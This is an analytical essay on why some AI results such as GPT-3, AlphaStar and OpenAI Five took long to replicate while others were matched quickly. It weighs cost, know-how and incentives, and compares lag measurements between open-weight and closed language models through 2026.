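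Agents do much better when they can compare their work with the original. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a test called MirrorCode, in which an agent rebuilds a whole program and can run the original as often as it likes. Someone copying AlphaStar or OpenAI Five has only recordings and a paper. Those experiments are also far larger than the ones in RECLAIM, which allowed 96 hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor for its most demanding papers. Training GPT-3 would take roughly 220,000 hours on the same chip at a realistic speed. An agent can learn from many mistakes in a small experiment, but a single mistake at GPT-3's scale can still waste weeks and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

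## Incentives, permissions and the choice not to copy

Tencent could afford to copy OpenAI Five and could very probably have learned how, but it built an agent for its own game instead. A group that can copy an AI result still needs a reason to do so, and the rewards are often small.

Most scientific credit goes to whoever gets a result first. OpenAI Five was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport, and a team that copied it could not make the same claim. Researchers who rebuild a system therefore look for something new to report. Han and colleagues presented their StarCraft agent, TStarBot-X, as a way to get strong play from much less computing power, and emphasised the techniques they had added to DeepMind's. Most developers of GPT-3-like models also changed the model's size, design or language.

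Copies are also hard to sell. Customers have little reason to switch to a product that is no better than the one they use, unless it is cheaper or gives them more control. A game agent has few potential buyers. The most likely one is the game's owner, which can use the agent to test and run the game, as Tencent does. The most likely buyer for a copy of OpenAI Five would have been Valve, which owns Dota 2.

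A result may go uncopied because nobody could copy it or because nobody tried. Announced plans, records of failed runs, and what a group did once it had the resources it lacked all help to show which. A group that got enough processors and used them for something else chose not to copy the result, while one that announced a copy and then built something smaller because the processors did not arrive probably could not.

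### Whether EleutherAI chose to stop at 20 billion parameters

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, but the largest model it trained in that effort was GPT-NeoX-20B. Cottier's survey for Rethink Priorities calls this a replication attempt that "has not succeeded". One EleutherAI participant says instead that the group could have built a model with 175 billion parameters but stopped at 20 billion, partly to avoid speeding up a race between AI developers.

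Records from the time mostly support Cottier. In early 2021, VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that EleutherAI's founders hoped to release a model of roughly GPT-3's size as soon as August. They had calculated that the processors Google lent them would need more than two years to train it. CoreWeave then offered its hardware in return for an open model that its customers could use. That July, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that its code could handle 175 billion parameters and that the group was waiting for hardware during a global shortage of processors.

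CoreWeave finished the cluster later that year, but it was too small for a model of GPT-3's size. Black and colleagues report that training GPT-NeoX-20B took 1,830 hours, or 76 days, and EleutherAI puts the training text at about 400 billion tokens. Training a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did, takes about 6.6 times as many operations, so at the same speed it would have taken roughly 16 months. A run that started in November 2021 would have ended in early 2023, long after Meta released OPT-175B. To train the larger model in a reasonable time, EleutherAI would have needed several times as many processors from CoreWeave.

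EleutherAI might have failed even with enough computing power. Sid Black, the lead developer, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skills and lacked only computing power. Cottier thought this was probably overconfident, but gave the team a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 if it had had enough computing power.

EleutherAI's public statements also fit poorly with a wish to avoid a race. *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed how simple such a model was to build. The group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, but it considered GPT-3's size safe because GPT-3 already existed. Anyone who accepted this argument had little reason to stop at 20 billion parameters.

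The participant's account may still be partly true. Black and colleagues did discuss the risk of speeding up AI development, and defended their release partly by arguing that the leading laboratories already had more powerful models. That defence is easier to make for a model with 20 billion parameters than for one with 175 billion. EleutherAI was also a loose group of volunteers with differing views. Concern about a race may have made some of them content with a smaller model, but its size was probably due to the shortage of hardware.

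### How publicity made GPT-3 worth copying

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free training software. The publicity came mainly from people using the model. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Toby Shevlane found that Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July and reached it in the week of 19–25 July. By then, early users of OpenAI's API were posting examples of GPT-3's output on Twitter, and the most popular posts showed the model writing working code.

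The effect of GPT-3's publicity on the plans of large laboratories is less clear. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a plausible range of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the publicity from the effects of the paper or inside knowledge. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3 appeared.

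People who only wanted to use GPT-3 could pay for access through OpenAI's API, so they had less reason to build their own model. But other companies also learned from the API how to make money from such a model. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the survey, Cottier notes that AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur both offered their models through APIs, as OpenAI had. AI21 Labs let anyone use the entry level of its API for free, which attracted customers and let the company see how they used the model.

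Restrictions on GPT-3 gave others a reason to copy it. OpenAI had licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, wanted to break what EleutherAI called Microsoft's monopoly. One EleutherAI volunteer recalled first becoming interested in the project while annoyed at not yet having API access.

### What Meta and BigScience wanted from openness

Meta and BigScience wanted researchers to have a model they could examine directly. At Meta, Zhang and colleagues argued that restricted access made it hard to study how large language models work and to reduce problems such as bias and toxic output. When BigScience announced BLOOM, it similarly complained that universities, nonprofits and small companies could hardly create or study such models, and said it was releasing BLOOM "to change this status quo". A model could serve this purpose without being better than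 GPT-3.

Recruitment gave Meta another reason to want the attention. The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* points out that the release made the company more attractive to young AI scientists, who were scarce. This is an outside interpretation, but it helps explain why Meta would spend millions of dollars on a model whose licence prohibited commercial use.

Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reports that more than 4,500 people and institutions asked for access to the model in under three months. Meta had approved 668 organisations by then, including about 300 universities.

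The first open copy also reduces the reward for making a second, because researchers who can already download one model of GPT-3's size gain much less from another that is no better. Zhang and colleagues warned that repeated efforts to replicate a model of this size would increase the field's use of computing power and energy.

### Permission to play

Researchers who copy a game agent depend on the game's owner, whereas a copied language model can be tested on public benchmarks without anyone's permission. Blizzard, which owns StarCraft, helped researchers a great deal with training. According to the paper *StarCraft II* (2017), Blizzard supplied the game program, an interface for controlling it and recorded matches, while DeepMind supplied software that made the interface easier to use. Tencent built TStarBot-X on an early version of DeepMind's software.

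Blizzard did not give outsiders the same help with testing. Han and colleagues explain that they could not place their agent in one of the game's official leagues because entering the ranking system through the public interface required Blizzard's permission. Without it, Tencent could not earn a rating against the general public, the kind of result that had made AlphaStar famous.

Some games do let bots compete. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for a small online strategy game whose public ranking includes both people and programs. The agent came first in the official weekly standings for ten weeks in a row. An earlier bot, zero v3, had won 54.8% of its 529 games there against Human.exe, a rule-based program. Developers can therefore test a new agent against both earlier bots and the best human players. This open ranking may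 be one reason independent developers have built strong bots for Generals.io, but the game is also far simpler than StarCraft II.

Maintaining a copy adds to the work of building it. Berner and colleagues had to adapt OpenAI Five about every two weeks to changes in Dota 2 or in their own code. A team that copied the agent would have to do similar work for as long as it wanted its version to play against the public, but would get most of the credit when that version first succeeded.

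Small Dota 2 projects struggled with the same problem. Ecosyste.ms' *dota2env* describes a free tool from 2021 for training Dota 2 agents. After each major update, its developer had to regenerate the map, add any new heroes, items and abilities, and correct the positions of objects such as trees. On Windows, the connection to the game sometimes dropped after a few thousand steps, which the developer could not fix because the fault was in Dota 2. The last change to the code came four months after the project began.

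Outsiders could still control Dota 2 from their own programs. The free tool *dotaservice* let a program send orders to the game and read back the results, and *DotaClient* used it to train agents by self-play. DotaClient's demonstration videos show only one-on-one games, and its training program processed about 1,000 steps a second, roughly a thousandth of OpenAI Five's rate. Ecosyste.ms dates DotaClient's last change to 29 March 2019, two weeks before OpenAI Five beat OG. A small project could not count on the help Valve had given OpenAI, but a large company could have asked for it, so limited access does not fully explain why no one built a copy.

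### Why StarCraft attracted more rebuilders than Dota 2

Tencent, SenseTime and inspir.ai all trained strong StarCraft II agents, and two of them released their work openly. One reason is that researchers can do useful work on a small part of the game. An agent that plays one race against itself on one map still plays a complete match, and people can judge it against Grandmasters. In Dota 2, the obvious smaller version is a one-on-one game, which leaves out the teamwork that made OpenAI Five impressive. Researchers could also use fewer heroes, but OpenAI had already limited the game to 17.

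A team rebuilding AlphaStar also had an obvious way to go further. AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, but its final version never played an official series against the world's best player. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had already beaten the world champions. The clearest way to surpass it was to play with all the heroes, which would have made the project harder and more expensive.

Tencent also had its own reasons to follow up on AlphaStar but not OpenAI Five. It had built two StarCraft agents before AlphaStar's full results appeared. Han and colleagues wanted to find out how well DeepMind's methods worked with less computing power, and hoped to give players and other agents a sparring partner. Tencent had its own game similar to Dota 2, Honor of Kings. It controlled the game's updates, could test an agent on the public whenever it liked, and could use the result in its own product. Copying OpenAI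 Five would have meant doing similar research on another company's game.

SenseTime used DI-star as an advertisement. In its announcement, it credited the agent's rapid training to its computing platform, SenseCore, and described the AI players and design tools it offers to game makers. Releasing the code also served this purpose, because SenseTime wanted the games industry to adopt its software. The motives of inspir.ai are less clear. It published neither code nor weights for its agent, so it was probably not trying to help other researchers.

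Together, these reasons made StarCraft a better choice than Dota 2 for a company that wanted to show what it could do with game agents, although copying the Dota 2 work was still possible.

Individuals and universities had fewer options, and two Dota 2 projects set goals that one person could reach. Bumi (2024), in *Training a Dota 2 Bot issuing High-level Strategic Commands*, judged that an agent as good as OpenAI Five needed more time and computing power than the average researcher has, and trained a bot to give only broad strategic orders. Malmö University's *Strategy tips for building your Dota 2 bot* comes from a contest in which entrants write a bot to beat the game's built-in AI as fast as possible.

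### The move from games to language models

By the time OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had become cheaper to copy, many of the people who might have copied them were working on language models. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper five months after its OpenAI Five paper, and the two papers share at least four authors, including Ilya Sutskever and Christopher Berner. Susan Zhang, another author of the OpenAI Five paper, is apparently also the first author listed on Meta's OPT paper, which would mean that someone who helped build OpenAI Five went on to lead a copy of GPT-3. DeepMind also began to scale up its language models soon after Geoffrey Irving arrived in October 2019, the same month it published AlphaStar's full results.

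Financial incentives also worked against replication. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and licensed GPT-3, and companies began to compete for people who could train such models. EleutherAI struggled to keep its volunteers because they were working for free while learning skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Several of its leading members left for OpenAI or new companies after GPT-NeoX-20B came out.

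These examples show the direction of the move but not its size, and not everyone made it. SenseTime announced DI-star in 2022, and Tencent published its second strong StarCraft agent, ROA-Star, in 2023. The move also came too late to explain why nobody started copying OpenAI Five in 2019, when language models attracted less attention. It better explains why nobody returned to the problem once the computing became cheaper.

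### How to test an explanation based on incentives

Weak incentives are too easy an explanation, because anyone can cite them after the fact for any system that nobody copied. On this reasoning, a company that copies a system must have had a good reason, and if it doesn't copy the system, the reward must have been too small. The explanation fits either outcome, so it can't predict which systems companies will copy.

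Avoiding this requires evidence of an incentive that predates the outcome or is independent of the decision to copy. The evidence for GPT-3 meets this standard fairly well. The surge of public interest in July 2020 and CoreWeave's offer to EleutherAI both came before any other company had published a model of GPT-3's size. The requests for OPT-175B came later, but they show demand from researchers, which is separate from Meta's decision to build the model. EleutherAI's much smaller GPT-Neo models had also been downloaded more than 100,000 times by July 2021.

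The evidence of demand for a copy of OpenAI Five is mixed. From 2013 to 2019, between 500,000 and a million people were typically playing Dota 2 at any time, and the prize money at the 2019 championship exceeded $35 million. Judging by the audience alone, one would have expected many copies. Interest in tools for building agents was much lower. On GitHub, where users can star software projects they like, DotaClient had 30 stars and dota2env had four. These low numbers are only weak evidence that nobody wanted a copy, because both tools were unfinished and a free agent that could beat professionals would surely have attracted more people.

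EleutherAI offers a better test, because its incentives changed while it still had the knowledge to train large models. By the end of 2022, other groups had released open models of GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI had new support from the company Stability AI. It did not return to its original plan. It said it had trained large models so that researchers could use them, and no longer needed to because others were providing them. Its next major release, Pythia, was a set of models with at most 13 billion parameters, designed for studying how models change during training. This is what we would expect if incentives drove the choice, although the loss of experienced members may also have influenced it.

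A similar test for Dota 2 would raise the reward without making the work easier. A sponsor could offer a large prize for an open agent that beats a professional team when play is limited to 17 heroes, or Valve could offer to buy one. Weak incentives were probably the main obstacle if a copy soon appeared, but missing know-how would be a better explanation if several well-funded teams tried and failed.

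## Slow cases compared with fast ones

Cost, tacit knowledge and weak incentives can each explain some of the delay in copying GPT-3, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. These explanations should also account for why others copied some results quickly. Within seven months, outsiders openly matched OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and o1, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and its protein program AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 2 took longer to match, although it was one of the cheapest of these systems to train.

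### Five results that outsiders matched

OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019, but at first released only a small version because it feared misuse. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a full-sized copy called OpenGPT-2, which took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. They trained it on their own imitation of OpenAI's training text and reported prediction errors similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. Another student, Connor Leahy, had announced a copy of the same size in June, but it turned out to be much weaker.

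AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses both to look ahead. The network learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game, which makes the next search stronger. DeepMind described the method in October 2017 but did not release the code or weights. Dan Huang estimated that the longest training run would have cost an outsider about $35 million at Google's public prices, more than any of the three slow cases.

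Within weeks of AlphaGo Zero's publication, Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, a volunteer project to copy it. He warned that ordinary hardware would need about 1,700 years to redo the training, so volunteers played the practice games on their own computers and sent in the results. Facebook had more hardware, and on 2 May 2018 it released ELF OpenGo, which had won all 14 of its games against four top professionals. A later version trained on 2,000 GPUs for nine days, which would cost about $1.3 million at $2.90 per GPU-hour. In 2019 David Wu's KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's strength with about a fiftieth of the computing. None of these programs played AlphaGo Zero, so nobody knows exactly when one matched it.

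AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind announced its results in November 2020 and published the paper, the weights and the code for running the model in July 2021, but not the training code. In June 2022, 19 months after the first results and 11 months after the paper, a group of academics and companies released OpenFold, a version with equal accuracy trained from scratch. The original had trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, which would cost roughly $34,000 at Google's price of $8 an hour for eight cores, so money was not the obstacle. Most biologists only wanted predictions, which they could already get for free from the original, so OpenFold mattered mainly to people who wanted to retrain or alter the model.

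DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to drugs and DNA. The May 2024 paper came with pseudocode and a website that limited daily use and barred commercial work. Hundreds of scientists signed a protest. In September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which succeeded on 77% of a standard set of drug-binding problems, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, under a licence that allowed commercial use, and ByteDance built another version called Protenix. Chai-1 came four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper and ten months after DeepMind previewed results from an unfinished version in October 2023.

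On 12 September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI revealed little more than that it had used reinforcement learning and that longer reasoning gave better answers, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights 130 days after the preview.

DeepSeek's method turned out to be simple. The model writes a group of answers to a problem whose solution a program can check, and each answer gets a reward, r, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

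A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of about +1.7 in training, and each wrong one about −0.6. A test version trained this way, with no human examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to over 70% on a difficult mathematics contest. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest and o1 scored 79.2%, but o1 did better on graduate-level science questions, with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%.

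Sources disagree about how useful R1 was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis that found R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for "any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but a copy's test scores can be a poor guide to its usefulness.

| Result | Lag to an open match | Approximate cost of one training run | What the developer had published | Value of a copy | Quality of the copy |
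|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 months | $50,000 | Paper and smaller versions | Research | Similar error on most tests |
| AlphaGo Zero | 6 to 7 months | $1.3 million (later version of ELF OpenGo) | Detailed paper | Analysis for Go players | Beat top professionals |
| AlphaFold 2 | 19 months, or 11 from the paper | $34,000 (original) | Paper, weights and code to run it | High for biology, but the original was free | Equal accuracy |
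| AlphaFold 3 | 4 months, or 10 from the preview | $270,000 (Chai-1) | Paper and pseudocode | High for drug development | About equal on drug binding |
| o1 | 4 months | $0.3 million, plus $5.6 million for the underlying model | Results, but almost no method | High for business | Equal in mathematics, weaker in science |
| GPT-3 | 23 months on request, 26 for anyone | $2 million (OPT-175B) | Detailed paper | High for business and research | Slightly weaker |
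| AlphaStar | None for all three races | $3.2 million for the TPUs alone (original) | Paper, pseudocode and game recordings | Research and publicity | Strong with a single race |
| OpenAI Five | None known | $2–7 million | Detailed paper and game recordings | Low outside Dota 2 | No copy |

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Cost explains only part of the difference between the slow and fast cases. Four of the five results that outsiders matched cost less to copy than any of the slow three, and the fifth, o1, needed only a cheap addition to a model that DeepSeek was already building. But the costs of the Go copy and OPT-175B differ by less than a factor of two, which would hardly have mattered to Facebook or Tencent. Cost has more effect on how many people can try. Two students could attempt GPT-2, while only companies and publicly funded groups could attempt GPT-3. AlphaFold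 2 doesn't fit the pattern, because it was very cheap to copy and still took longer than the other four.

How much a developer published is a poor predictor of how quickly others replicated its work. OpenAI disclosed far less about o1 than about GPT-3 or OpenAI Five, yet o1 was among the quickest to be matched. This counts against the idea that leads usually last because rivals lack information. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they last because rivals lack tacit knowledge, since DeepSeek's engineers already had plenty of it. They had published DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, only a month before R1.

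Incentives explain the difference better, and in some cases there was evidence of them before a copy appeared. Drug companies could not use AlphaFold 3, and scientists had protested publicly. OpenAI was charging several times as much for o1's output as for its ordinary model's. Go players around the world wanted a strong program to study with, but there was no similar incentive to copy OpenAI Five. GPT-3 fits this explanation less well, because it was not replicated for almost two years despite enormous public interest. The laboratories that could afford to replicate it were slow to commit, and the volunteers who wanted a copy did not have the money to make one.

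Most of the fast copiers also already had most of what they needed, an advantage that none of the three explanations fully covers. Facebook had built a Go program before AlphaGo Zero, the teams replicating AlphaFold 3 could start from published AlphaFold 2 code, and DeepSeek had its language model. The first companies to follow GPT-3, by contrast, had to learn to train models of that size while they built them. How long replication takes therefore depends partly on how far the new result is from what competitors were already doing.

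AlphaGo Zero is the most useful comparison for the game agents, since it was also an expensive game program from DeepMind with no released weights. But Go has short, fixed rules that nobody owns. Anyone can simulate a game in a fraction of a second, and volunteers can share the work. Anyone trying to replicate the Dota 2 agent needed a slow commercial game that its owner kept changing. Of the three explanations, incentives relative to cost fit these eight cases best, though eight hand-picked cases could fit many other explanations.

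### How far open models trail closed ones

For current language models, researchers now compare the best open-weight model with the best closed models over time, instead of tracking each replication separately.

| Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
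| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| AISI's computer-security tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla's estimate from task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's computer-security index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka's comparison | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

In October 2025, Epoch AI plotted the best scores of closed and open models over time and measured how many months the open models lagged behind. The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounds to three, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI ignored differences that were not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, counted as matching GPT-4's 126 after about 14 months. The lag also varied widely over time, and in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B briefly matched the best closed model.

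For 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the samples, which is a lenient test. The average lag was four months, which corresponds to a gap of 8 points on the index. The rise from three months to four may not mean that open models are falling further behind, because the calculation changed and four months is well within the earlier range.

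Another method sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, the lag is 4.3 months on every threshold that OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass and DeepSeek-R1 the first open one. Open models trailed by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on private ones. The lag may be shorter on public benchmarks because developers tuned their models for those tests or let the questions slip into the training data. The comparison is imperfect because the private tests cover different skills, several are not fully private, and testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make them perform slightly worse.

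The lag has been studied most closely in computer security, because it is the time defenders have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* also found the model's security skills similar to those of a closed model released four months earlier, but put its general ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, the next version, was six to seven months behind in security.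 These estimates differ on whether security lags more than other abilities.

Mozilla compared open and closed models using data from METR, a research group that measures the longest tasks a model can finish half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, the gap equals about 4.4 months of progress (5.5 × log₂(1.74)).

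The most recent lag is also one of the shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Raschka calculated that the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December, only because no better open model had appeared.

In June, Dborin (2026) extended the trend of one popular index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not believe the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days, measured on a related index, suggests that Dborin was right to doubt it.

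### Why an equal score is a weak test

An index averages many tests, so two models can have the same score but different abilities. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gave Moonshot's earlier model K3 a score of 57, comparable to those of the closed models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The same week, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 had scored 32.2% in a British and American security assessment, while top US models averaged 76.2%. Those US models may have been stronger than the two K3 had matched, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is very large for a model that looked only slightly behind. One test in that assessment requires a model to turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

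K3 did much better on office work. On a private test of tasks such as making spreadsheets and presentations, Artificial Analysis rated it at 1,543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. On a standard Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two. Open models therefore don't always look weaker on private tests. The scores don't reflect time or cost, however, and K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

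The choice of index can change which model is ahead. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one index at launch, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1. The two models were level on the index Raschka used, which keeps a common scale over time.

Developers can also have a financial interest in their index scores. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that high scores directly affect the share price of Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models. The article describes the scores as real but GLM-5.3 as probably narrower than its American rivals, partly because it handles only text. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese laboratories can keep up on any skill for which someone can build a training exercise resembling the benchmark. Lambert expects them to have more trouble in fields such as law and accounting, where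 the data is private and good tests are scarce.

Replicating a system is harder than matching its average score across many tasks, because strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. A StarCraft agent that plays only one of the game's three races superbly has not replicated AlphaStar, though it might have tied AlphaStar on an index that averaged the three races with a dozen other games.

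### Copies that nobody sees

All of these lags leave out results that nobody ever matches, because the threshold method can only count a gap after an open model has closed it. OpenAI Five, for example, would be missing from such a statistic. An average of four months is therefore little evidence of how often a lead doesn't end.

The slow cases have the opposite bias. People remember AlphaStar and OpenAI Five partly because no full copy appeared, while hundreds of results that others copied within weeks attract no comment. Nobody has drawn a random sample of important AI results and traced what happened to each, so the share that went uncopied is unknown.

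Release dates can misstate the lag between closed and open models because developers hold models back for different lengths of time. Interconnects argues that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a closed model is released three months after it is finished and an open one almost immediately, a four-month gap between releases means the open developer finished about seven months later. Limited releases also complicate the count. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their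 finding fits the lag that Epoch AI measured.

Developers today can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. GPT-3's early imitators mostly trained on text written by people, so they had to work out for themselves how to reproduce its abilities. By March 2023, researchers at Stanford University had made Alpaca, a small model that followed instructions, by tuning one of Meta's LLaMA models on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They spent less than $600. Alpaca imitated the style of OpenAI's model much better than its knowledge.

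It is unclear how much distillation shortens the lag at the frontier. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included some text written by OpenAI's models. Interconnects doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up, because Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving an existing model much more reinforcement learning, and the practice tasks and infrastructure this requires cannot be distilled. Followers can buy some of the tasks, however. According to Lambert, leading US laboratories pay very high prices for new tasks, which followers later get at a steep discount. The more followers rely on the leader's outputs or suppliers, the less a short lag shows about how long they would have needed alone.

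The gap between open and closed models is also a poor measure of the gap between rival companies. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1, with overlapping margins of error. The best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. Open models alone would have suggested that OpenAI was several months ahead of its competitors, when these three had almost caught up.

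The lack of a public replication is poor evidence that rivals were unable to produce one. Outsiders learned of Gopher about a year after it was trained, and only because DeepMind chose to publish. A company that privately trained an agent as good as OpenAI Five would have had much less reason to announce it.
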